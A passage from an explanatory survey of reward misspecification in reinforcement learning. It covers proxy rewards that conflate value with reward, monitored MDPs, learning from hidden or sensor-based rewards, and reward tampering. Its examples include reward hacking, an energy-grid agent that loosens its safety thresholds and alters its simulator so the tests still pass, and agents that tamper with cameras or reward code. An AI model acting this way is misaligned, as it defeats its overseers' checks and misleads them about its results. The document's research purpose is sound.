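- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. If the agent chooses "move", it reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. "Move" takes the agent to the terminal goal.
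- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The agent can also choose "stay", which keeps it in the common state or at the instrumental goal. It maximizes its average reward per step. An example would be a robot that waits for a spill, takes out a mop and then cleans up.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves spends about 98% of its time in the common state and just under 1% in each of the others. Its average reward is 0.01 × (100 − 1) ÷ 1.02, or about 0.97 per step, the highest possible.

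Now suppose the designer raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 5, since taking out the mop is a step towards cleaning. Always moving then earns an average proxy reward of 0.01 × (100 + 5) ÷ 1.02, or about 1.03, while an agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there gets 5 per step. The robot therefore takes out the mop and holds it forever. Its average intended reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

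The terminal goal is worth 20 times as much as the bonus, but each visit means a wait of about 100 steps, while the agent can collect the bonus at every step. If the proxy reward in the common state is 0, the agent gets stuck whenever the proxy reward at the instrumental goal exceeds εM ÷ (1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. A bonus of one twentieth of M is enough to cause this if ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with the *relative value* V\*(s), which is the total reward above the long-run average that the agent can expect from state s onwards under the best policy. In the example, the instrumental goal has a lower reward than the common state by 1 but a higher relative value by about 97, because the terminal goal comes next. A proxy *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

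(1 − β) × r + β × V\*

where r is the intended reward. With these numbers, any β above about 2% traps the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent's average intended reward is −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

#### How learned rewards confuse means with ends

Conflation can arise without a deliberate bonus. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The learning algorithm assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. But a person may also consider the agent's situation at the end of each clip, and prefer the one where it is left holding the mop.

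Suppose people's choices depend on the rewards in a clip plus the relative value of its final state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and unlimited comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is V\* plus a constant, which completely conflates reward with value. With this learned reward and ε at 0.01, the agent gets stuck for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

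The underlying difficulty extends beyond this method. Skalse (2025) observes in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring a reward from someone's behaviour requires a model of how the two are related, and that any realistic model will contain errors. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed a better model, which explicitly includes the value of the final state and learns both reward and value from people's choices. It addresses this particular error, but the designer still has to separate reward from value accurately, since confusing them even slightly can be enough to make maximising the reward go wrong.

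Similar behaviour has occurred in experiments. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another case, designers rewarded an agent in a boat race for hitting targets along the course, and it circled through the same targets without finishing the lap. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

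Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then build up to longer periods. A learned proxy reward might give credit for each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist and so brings in no further reward. The policy with the most proxy reward might therefore repeat the short exercises indefinitely.

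Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and a general theorem has yet to be proved. They expect similar trouble where an agent can't visit high-reward states often but can easily revisit high-value states whose rewards are well below average. They acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real rewards.

Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed how to add such rewards without changing which policies are better, by rewarding changes in progress rather than progress itself. In the example, the robot would gain 5 when it took out the mop and lose 5 when it moved to the next state, so holding the mop would earn nothing extra.

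### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

Each of these failures can be fixed once someone notices it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that fixing failures as they are noticed stops working as agents become more capable. They consider *consequentialist* rewards, which depend on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them. They claim that, under certain conditions, maximising a fixed reward of this kind leads to catastrophe unless the reward contains a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants.

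Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* reflects no knowledge of the environment or the intended reward. A humanoid robot with a randomly initialized neural network, for instance, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. An *uninformed reward* contains no information about either, but the agent that maximizes it knows the environment well. Such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, which is much worse than lying on the floor in the cases the researchers consider. They count a result as catastrophic if the expected intended reward falls below V†, a threshold between the expected intended rewards of these two cases.

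Their lower bound on the information in a safe proxy is

I ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V†, q)

Here I is the *mutual information* between the intended reward and the proxy, and the designer must supply at least I bits. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number q is the average result of maximizing the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. D measures the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q, and it grows as q approaches 0.

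As a simplified case of the formula, suppose all outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy reward, but the agent finds out and chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To make a good result likely, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in most of the million groups. The designer therefore has to account for each group, even though the agent will choose from only one.

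If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is not much data for modern machine learning. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent that maintains software, where a full record of one possible future might take terabytes and the reward might have to cover millions or billions of alternatives. But specifying an entire future takes far more information than picking out a safe one. By their own calculation, the information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and would be about 10 bits if one in a thousand were safe. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is extraordinarily unlikely to be attainable.

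The theorem also assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where the reward is the same within each group but independent between groups. Human preferences probably have more structure. For example, a rule against killing people, if an agent could apply it reliably, would exclude an enormous number of bad outcomes with very little information. The theorem further assumes that the intended reward is independent of what is attainable, that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the agent maximizes it exactly.

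Even so, the argument exposes a real weakness in fixing failures one at a time. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but it is hard to foresee every alternative that a capable agent might find.

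Limiting the agent's optimization can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive information budget, optimizing some proxy within that budget to the right degree does better than the best uninformed policy. They call this result *Goldilocks' Law*. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the actual environment, but it doesn't give designers a way to find the right proxy or degree of optimization.

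The other remedy is for the agent to keep learning what the designer wants, which the theorem rules out by fixing the reward. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. The story could have ended well if the genie had asked whether Midas meant food too.

### Staying close to behaviour that is already known

Limiting optimization requires a baseline. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a *reference policy* whose behaviour is already known, and define a nearly right reward in terms of the situations that policy encounters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on this definition.

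A proxy is *r-correlated* with the intended reward if their ordinary correlation coefficient is r, with r above 0, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often they occur. Reward hacking is then defined as maximising such a proxy and getting a lower intended return than the reference policy. This definition therefore excludes harmless disagreements about how to rank two policies that nobody would use.

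Suppose a cleaning robot earns proxy reward for the dirt it collects, and its reference policy divides its time as follows:

| Activity | Share of time | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Idling | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Tipping dirt out and collecting it again | 0.1% | 3 | −5 |

The proxy reward has a high correlation of 0.88 with the intended reward, but the robot maximises the proxy by tipping out dirt all the time, which lowers its average intended reward from 0.495 to −5. Tipping out dirt hardly affects the correlation because the reference policy does it only a thousandth of the time. Anything the reference policy never does has no effect on the correlation, however wrong its proxy reward is.

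Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is *occupancy-regularized policy optimization*, or ORPO. It subtracts a penalty for visiting states and taking actions in different proportions from the reference policy. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which one calculates by squaring the new share of each state and action, dividing by the old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1. Always vacuuming gives 1 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 1, and always tipping out dirt gives 1 ÷ 0.001 − 1 = 999. ORPO then maximizes

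average proxy reward − λ√χ²

where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, multiplied by √(1 − r²). In the example, λ is about 0.24. The reference policy scores 0.50, always vacuuming scores 0.76, and always tipping out dirt scores −4.55. The highest-scoring plan still tips out dirt about 1% of the time, but its average intended reward is about 0.93, nearly twice that of the reference policy.

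The penalty limits the harm for a simple reason. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the intended reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the intended reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². In these rescaled units,

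gain in intended reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r

For a robot that always vacuums, this guarantees a gain of 0.31 on the original scale, while the actual gain is 0.505.

The guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, so it is of little use if that policy is poor. It also rules nothing out if the agent does anything the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. This is a serious restriction for a designer who uses reinforcement learning to discover new behaviour.

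#### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues treat the problem as a contest. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the intended reward that makes the policy look worst, subject to the correlation r and a fixed mean and variance under the reference policy. The agent then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. They solve the adversary's problem exactly, which gives a different bound:

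gain in intended reward ≥ r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²)

Here a is the policy's average proxy reward in the rescaled units. Subtracting a² reduces the penalty for the part of the policy's departure that collects more proxy reward, because the adversary must respect the correlation. For always vacuuming, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.31 to 0.41. For always tipping out dirt, the bound is a loss of 5.5, which equals the actual loss.

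They compared the two methods in five simulated environments, several of which came from earlier experiments on misspecified rewards by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. In the traffic environment, the proxy rewards speed, while the intended reward measures commuting time. In the pandemic environment, the proxy omits political costs, so it is a case of the missing-attribute problem. Two others involve controlling blood glucose and watering tomatoes in a gridworld. In the last, a language model is trained with a small reward model, and a much larger one stands in for the intended reward. They trained each policy with five random seeds.

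The new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the intended reward. A second version also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It did best when the worst case could use only those features, but its performance fell when the intended reward included features it hadn't seen in training. Liu and colleagues also tested the trained policies, without further training, in the traffic and pandemic environments on 1,000 randomly sampled sets of feature weights at each level of correlation. The first version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, though the differences in average shrank as the correlation fell.

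ORPO's weakness came partly from too little training of one neural network in its original version. Both methods use such a network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does. Training this network more gave ORPO better worst-case returns and made it spend much less time in situations the reference policy never visited.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because that method maximises worst-case return, which is also the main measure. Liu and colleagues also left out runs that entered situations the reference policy never visited, and reported separately how often such runs occurred. The adversary could make the reward in those situations arbitrarily low, so they have no meaningful worst case, but they are also where an unexpected failure is most likely.

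Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the intended reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The ORPO experiments had used the intended return to choose r, which a designer can't do in practice. Someone could estimate r by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but if they see only part of what the agent did, the estimate measures the proxy's correlation with their judgement, not with the intended reward.

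## What does an agent learn when its reward depends on things it cannot see?

Hidden information causes problems even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose a program computes the intended reward from the true state, while the agent acts only on its observations. Training in a simulator often works this way, because the program running the simulation has access to its full state. Bowling and colleagues call the designer's goal in this case an objective goal, which can depend on things the agent doesn't observe.

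Since the agent can't know what reward an action will bring, the best it can do is maximise the expected reward under its belief. If b(s) is the probability it gives to state s, the expected immediate reward for action a is

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a)

and the best policy maximises the expected sum of these amounts. The belief depends only on what the agent has observed and done. Two states that produce the same history therefore lead to the same belief, and the policy treats them alike, however different their rewards are.

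### The value of checking

The cleaning robot arrives in a room where the floor looks clean. It believes there is dirt under the carpet with probability 0.2. It can declare the job done at once, or it can lift the carpet and clean properly, which costs 3 and always leaves the floor clean. A clean floor earns 10, so the expected rewards are:

- **Declare the job done:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- **Check and clean:** 10 − 3 = 7

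The policy with the highest expected reward never lifts a carpet, so one room in five stays dirty. More training won't change this, because no other policy with the same observations earns more. If the probability of dirt is p, declaring the job done without checking earns 10 × (1 − p) on average, and checking earns more only when p is above 0.3.

A robot that could see through carpets would clean only the dirty rooms and earn an average reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 per room. Information about the carpet can therefore add at most 9.4 − 8 = 1.4 per room. If the robot can lift a corner to look and then clean only where it finds dirt, it should do so as long as looking reduces its reward by no more than 1.4 per room.

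An imperfect clue also helps if the robot can observe it without losing reward. Suppose 80% of carpets with dirt under them have a visible lump, and so do 10% of those without dirt. A lump raises the probability of dirt to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or two thirds, and its absence lowers it to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or one in 19. The robot now cleans all the rooms with a lump, a third of which were already clean, and no others. Its average reward rises to 8.88, and only 4% of rooms stay dirty.

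### A wrong reward or an unexpected result?

The robot maximised the intended reward as well as its observations allowed, so there was no misspecification or reward hacking by the definitions used so far. An owner who finds dirt under one carpet in five may still conclude that the reward was wrong.

The owner should accept this if the reward numbers match what she wants. With one dirty carpet in five, the robot would lose 15 points to checking for each dirty carpet it found, and gain 10 for the clean floor. If she understands this and still wants every carpet checked, she values a clean floor at more than 15, and the reward set that value too low. Or she may tolerate some dirt but object to being told that a dirty room is done. In that case the reward left out the accuracy of the robot's reports, and a penalty of more than 5 for each false report would make checking the better choice.

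If the robot gets a bonus each time it checks under the carpet, and the bonus outweighs the effort of lifting the carpet, it may lift the same carpet all day, like the robot that held its mop forever under the kind of reward that Marklund and colleagues studied. Making it easier to look would avoid this problem because it leaves the value of a clean floor unchanged.

### Rewards as a source of information

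A reward that depends on the hidden state also carries information about that state, so an agent that receives the reward during training has an extra sensor.

Suppose the training system displays a provisional score as soon as the robot declares a room done, and the robot can still go back. The best policy is to declare every room done and then clean the ones that score 0. This earns the full 9.4 without any unnecessary cleaning. But nobody computes the score once the robot is in use. If the software records the missing score as 0, the robot cleans every room and earns 7. If it records the missing score as 10, the robot cleans none and earns 8. The policy performed well in training partly because it relied on a score that is unavailable in use.

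The designer can avoid this by giving the reward only to the learning algorithm and not to the policy. The policy then behaves the same way after the scoring stops. But if the robot moves to a building with dirt under half the carpets, declaring the job done earns only 5, while checking still earns 7. A robot that never checks and receives no reward signal has no evidence that anything has changed.

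### Imperceptible rewards

The robot in these examples already knows how often carpets hide dirt. An agent that has to learn such facts without ever receiving a reward faces a harder problem. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) formalizes this problem. In one of its examples, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She usually can't see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

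Kosoy starts with a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state and need not appear in any observation. The agent knows which states, actions and observations are possible, but not how the environment behaves. In general, such an agent can't learn what to do, even if no mistake is irreversible. Kosoy's counterexample has two actions and two hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a reward of 1 and the second to a reward of 0, and under the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent's observations are the same in every case, so it can never learn which hypothesis is true.

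Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but it hides how much the agent loses through ignorance. The usual measure of that loss is *regret*, the difference between what the agent earns and what it would earn if it had known the true environment from the start. If the two hypotheses in the example are equally likely, each action has an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that knew the environment would earn 1 per step, so the regret is 0.5 per step. After the substitution, the informed agent also appears to earn 0.5, so the regret falls to zero even though the agent has learned nothing.

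Kosoy's solution is to restrict the reward to differences that the agent could in principle detect. She defines an *instrumental state* by the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after every possible course of action. If two hidden states give the same probabilities throughout, they count as one instrumental state and have the same reward. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state, subject to two conditions:

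- It is continuous, so its value does not jump between states that are almost indistinguishable.
- It is affine, so a probabilistic mixture of two states is worth the corresponding weighted average of their rewards. No experiment can distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the two states.

Her first theorem shows that this is equivalent to a more practical definition. For every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and a bounded way of scoring what the agent observes, such that the average score equals the reward of the state where the experiment began. For dirt under a carpet, the experiment is to lift the carpet and look. A difference that no experiment could reveal can't affect an instrumental reward.

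The experiment may take a lot of resources or even destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent whose goal is to have paperclips and that has a closed box of scrap metal. Levers outside the box control machinery that can shape the metal, and a shutter lets the agent look in. But opening the shutter makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin whatever it has made. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it must leave the shutter closed most of the time to make and keep paperclips.

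Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, but only for agents that see the state and don't know its reward. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight and has to find out which metal is heavier. The learning algorithm alternates between acting on a hypothesis drawn from its current beliefs and running experiments to estimate the reward. The proof assumes that no mistakes are irreversible and that the experiments end within a bounded average time. The bound applies as the discount factor approaches 1, when the agent gives great weight to the distant future and has time to benefit from what it learns.

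Some reasonable goals fall outside this class. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its own body, which is valuable only if the person survives. Once destroyed, the robot can't run an experiment to find out whether the person did. If all it "observes" after its destruction is a fixed signal that it no longer exists, an instrumental reward gives the same value to a successful sacrifice and a useless one.

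### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

Most agents are in a less extreme position, because someone or something scores their actions some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) models this with two connected processes, an environment and a *monitor*. The environment generates a reward rₑ at every step. The monitor, such as a homeowner or a set of sensors, determines whether the agent sees rₑ or only the symbol ⊥, meaning no reward is visible. The monitor has its own states and actions and can generate a reward rₘ, which is negative if monitoring is penalised. The agent's goal is to maximise the total of rₑ + rₘ, including every rₑ it doesn't see.

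The separation matters because the monitor doesn't change how good the agent's actions are. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is still a bad result, even though the robot receives no penalty at the time and the water may dry before she returns. The agent here sees the state but may not see the reward, unlike in an ordinary POMDP, where the state is hidden. A single problem can combine both kinds of hidden information.

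Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling a missing reward on a three-by-three grid. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.2 for each monitored step. The simplest version has no penalty cells, the second adds penalty cells that subtract 10, and the third also replaces the request for monitoring with a button that turns the monitor on and off.

| Treatment of a missing reward | Versions solved (of 3) | What went wrong |
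|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0 | The agent walked over penalty cells unmonitored |
| Skip the learning update | 0 | The agent always sought monitoring and acted randomly when the monitor was off |
| Learn separate values for rₑ and rₘ, and maximise their sum | 2 | With the button, the agent got stuck against a wall |
| Learn separate values, and put rₑ first | 2 | With the button, the agent left the monitor on |
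| Predict it from rewards seen earlier | 3 | Nothing |

All five methods always reached these results within 10,000 steps, over 100 runs. The first is the most worrying, because the agent asked for monitoring only when it expected a positive reward. The cause was a learning algorithm that recorded 0 where the real reward was −10, although the agent looked like one that misbehaves when nobody is watching.

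The fifth method keeps a running average of the rewards seen for each state and action, and uses that average whenever the reward is missing. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, it can eventually observe every environment reward, and the monitor never shows a false one. Learning takes longer than when the reward is always visible, up to twice as long in their experiments with noisy rewards.

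#### Seeking rewards and assuming the worst

An agent also has to decide when feedback is worth losing some reward. A common approach is to explore optimistically, assuming that an option is very good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin or a more distant large one, but can see what the coins are worth only after it presses a button. Each step brings a small penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the small one to end the penalties sooner. It never learns that the large coin would have earned it more reward overall, even with the extra penalties.

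Optimism also fails when some rewards can never be seen, because the agent may keep trying to observe them forever. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm that assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen. To keep this pessimism from discouraging exploration, the algorithm reserves some episodes for trying to observe those rewards. With more experience, its policy approaches the one with the highest worst-case total reward.

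The bound on the number of poor decisions is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the agent sees the reward one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as it would be if it always saw the reward. In a test with this probability, the algorithm learned much more slowly but still found the policy with the best worst case. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. Across 48 benchmark problems, the algorithm did better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 and about as well on the other five.

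Assuming the worst can have a large downside. If nobody ever scored the rooms that the cleaning robot declared done, this rule would give them a reward of 0, and the robot would check every carpet. With dirt under one carpet in five, checking every carpet loses 1 per room compared with never checking, though it leaves every room clean.

#### Generalising to what nobody scored

These algorithms keep a separate entry for each state and action, which isn't possible in large problems. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) used neural networks to predict missing rewards for a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for overwatering and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It saw these rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water plants about equally well in both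 halves, although a method that treats every state separately could not have learned what to do on the right.

The same ability caused harm when the researchers put cacti only in the right half. Watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1, but the robot never saw this penalty, and it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. The network had extended what it learned about ordinary plants to cacti because they looked similar.

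In a third test, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tended to differ for unfamiliar plants, so the researchers optimised the policy for the least favourable predictions. The resulting policies watered one unfamiliar plant type about 80% less than before and ordinary plants slightly more often. But in this test the robot had seen the penalty for watering cacti in the monitored half, so the result doesn't show that the method would have protected the cacti in the earlier experiment, where the robot had seen only examples of plants that benefit from water.

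### Giving the learning algorithm the full state

In simulation, a designer can use the hidden state during training without giving it to the policy. A common way to do this is *asymmetric actor-critic* learning. The actor is the policy and receives only its history of observations and actions. The critic is a separate network that predicts the return, and the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. The critic can use the hidden state because only the actor is used after training.

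Giving the critic only the state is a mistake. Suppose the robot lifts a corner of the carpet and sees dirt. Looking hasn't changed the state, so the critic predicts the same return before and after, and looking appears to bring a penalty and no benefit. In fact the expected return has changed, because the robot will now clean the dirt instead of declaring the job done. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) identified fundamental problems with such critics and proposed an unbiased version. In tests where much of the state was hidden, this version learned faster, found better policies, or both.

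*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) avoids the bias by giving the critic both the state and the history. It also proves that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, the standard form of the algorithm can still need a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state, not just the full state, without biasing the policy updates. In its experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

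None of this changes which policy is best. A critic with access to the state can predict that declaring the job done will earn 10 in one room and 0 in another, but the policy can't distinguish those rooms. Averaged over all rooms, declaring still earns 8 and checking earns 7, so the best policy declares without checking and leaves one room in five dirty.

Training the policy to copy an expert who sees the hidden state is riskier. An expert who can see the dirt cleans one room in five. A policy that can't see the dirt can copy only how often the expert cleans, so it cleans a random fifth of the rooms. Its average reward is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.8, which is worse than never checking, and 16% of rooms stay dirty.

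An expert's records can also mislead an agent that learns rewards from them. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the example of medical records that omit something the doctor noticed, such as how severe the symptoms were. If that information affected both the treatment chosen and the patient's recovery, the records don't show what the treatment itself achieved. In the carpet expert's records, every room declared done earned 10 and every room cleaned earned 7. A robot that treated these figures as the expected rewards would never check, even in a building with dirt under half the carpets. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos treat the missing information as the hidden part of a POMDP and estimate the true expected rewards from recorded variables related to it. This works only if those variables are informative enough.

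### What memory can and cannot repair

Memory helps when an earlier observation distinguished between states that now look the same. Suppose the robot looks after one room for ten days and receives a reward each day. Dirt is under the carpet at the start with probability 0.2, and no new dirt arrives. If the robot checks only on the first day, it earns 10 × 10 − 3 = 97. If it never checks, it earns 80 on average. Checking is worthwhile even over two days, with a return of 17 instead of 16, because the robot loses 3 only once but benefits on both days.

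The robot has to remember that it has checked. Without memory, every day looks the same, so a robot following a fixed rule must either check daily, for a total of 70, or never check. A robot that checks at random, with probability 0.22 each day, does better, earning about 87 on average, but it still wastes effort checking under a carpet where it has already cleaned.

Memory can't provide information that no observation contained. After ten days without lifting the carpet or seeing a reward, the robot would still put the probability of dirt at 0.2, even if it remembered everything it had seen. The designer can make this ignorance permanent by treating each day as a separate training episode. The robot then gets no credit for how a check improves later days, so it learns never to check and has nothing useful to remember.

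## What does an agent learn when the reward reads only sensors?

The cleaning robot in the last section had less information than the program that scored it. The reverse is more common outside a simulator, where no program can read the true state. Designers there compute the reward from cameras, counters and other instruments, and the agent may have information that these instruments miss. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical commentary, quotes a proposal to train future agents this way because the world will offer "no shortage of grounded signals to provide a basis for reward".

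### A camera that can't see under the carpet

Suppose someone has spilled coffee grounds on the open floor, and a program computes a cleaning robot's reward from a ceiling camera's picture. The robot receives 10 if the picture shows no dirt, minus its effort, which is 3 for cleaning properly and 1 for sweeping the dirt under the carpet.

| Plan | Reward from the camera | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
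| Leave the spill | 0 | 0 |
| Clean it up | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Sweep it under the carpet | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The robot learns to sweep dirt under the carpet. Giving it better sensors wouldn't help, because it can already locate the dirt, and more training only makes it sweep more reliably. The designer may have had no warning, because the sensor-based reward and the intended reward would match perfectly in the records of a robot that had never swept anything under the carpet.

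A second sensor under the carpet helps even if it works only part of the time. If it detects the dirt with probability q and cancels the reward of 10, sweeping dirt under the carpet earns 9 − 10q on average, so cleaning is better once q exceeds 0.2. With an extra penalty of 30 for any dirt the sensor finds, q needs to exceed only 0.05. This works only if the robot can't tell when the sensor is on, since otherwise it can sweep dirt under the carpet whenever the sensor is off.

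### Rewards on single observations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general argument in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*. He imagines a reward function that gives each image from an agent's camera the score a wise person would give it after long thought. Even this reward has a problem, because many states of the world produce the same image. A black image could mean almost anything, and a picture of people dying could be real or faked.

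Turner assumes that the agent is farsighted and can compute the best policy, that its observations don't determine the state, and that the reward depends only on the current observation. He concludes that there may then be no reward function for which most optimal policies behave as the designer wants.

A small version of the carpet example shows how this can happen. The camera takes one picture a minute for ten minutes, and each picture shows only whether there is visible dirt. Proper cleaning takes three minutes and sweeping takes one. Let the reward be x for a picture without dirt and y for a picture with dirt. The returns are:

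- **Sweep:** 9x + y
- **Clean:** 7x + 3y
- **Do nothing:** 10y

Sweeping is best if x is larger than y, and doing nothing is best if y is larger. If they are equal, all three plans tie, so no choice of x and y makes cleaning the single best plan.

Letting the reward depend on all ten pictures doesn't help here, because the robot can wait two minutes and then sweep, which produces the same pictures as cleaning. A detailed video would help, since it would show the broom moving towards the carpet. Turner similarly thought the argument extended to rewards based on the last few observations, but that richer observations would probably ease the problem. He also excluded from the argument methods in which people grade whole trajectories, and fully observable environments, where a designer can reward the right action in each state.

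The argument also implies that nobody can tell what behaviour a reward encourages from the reward function alone. A reward for blue pixels might lead an agent to look at blue objects. If the agent can put a blue screen in front of its camera, the same reward favours keeping the screen there forever.

Turner later withdrew the post. He now thinks it was a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because in many cases a reward acts more like a learning rate for each piece of training data, a view that a later section examines. This is a good reason not to infer what a trained network will do from what an optimal policy would do, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which concerns only optimal policies. The withdrawn argument still has some force on Turner's newer view, because a reward computed from the ten pictures can't reinforce cleaning more strongly than a sweep that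 produces the same pictures.

### Blind spots and tampering

When the robot sweeps dirt under the carpet, the camera and its program still work as designed. A robot could also interfere with the equipment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the two cases and divides interference by what the agent changes.

| What the robot does | What it changes | Name |
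|---|---|---|
| Sweeps dirt under the carpet | Only the room | Gaming the reward |
| Tapes a picture of a clean floor over the lens | The relation between the room and the image | Tampering with the reward function's input |
| Edits the program so that every image scores 10 | The reward function | Tampering with the reward function |

Whether an action counts as tampering depends partly on the designer's intentions. A camera with a photograph taped over it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state hasn't changed, but its relation to the features that matter for the task, such as dirt, has. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering when the agent pushes that second relation outside the range the designer intended. A robot that drags the carpet over a spill is a borderline case, because it changes which part of the floor the camera can show.

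A designer can deal with a blind spot by adding a sensor or changing the reward, but an agent that can tamper with its sensors may be able to disable the new one.

#### When tampering pays

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to analyse tampering. These diagrams have a node for each action, reward and other relevant variable, with arrows showing which variables can affect which. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Such a goal requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through the event, to a reward. A chain makes the goal possible but not certain, because the variables may turn out to have no effect on one another.

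The designer wants the agent to gain reward through the chain *action → state → reward*. If the agent can also alter the reward function, it can gain reward through a second chain, *action → reward function → reward*.

One example is a gridworld where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. Visiting a person on the board corrects it. Two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives sets both to +1, then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

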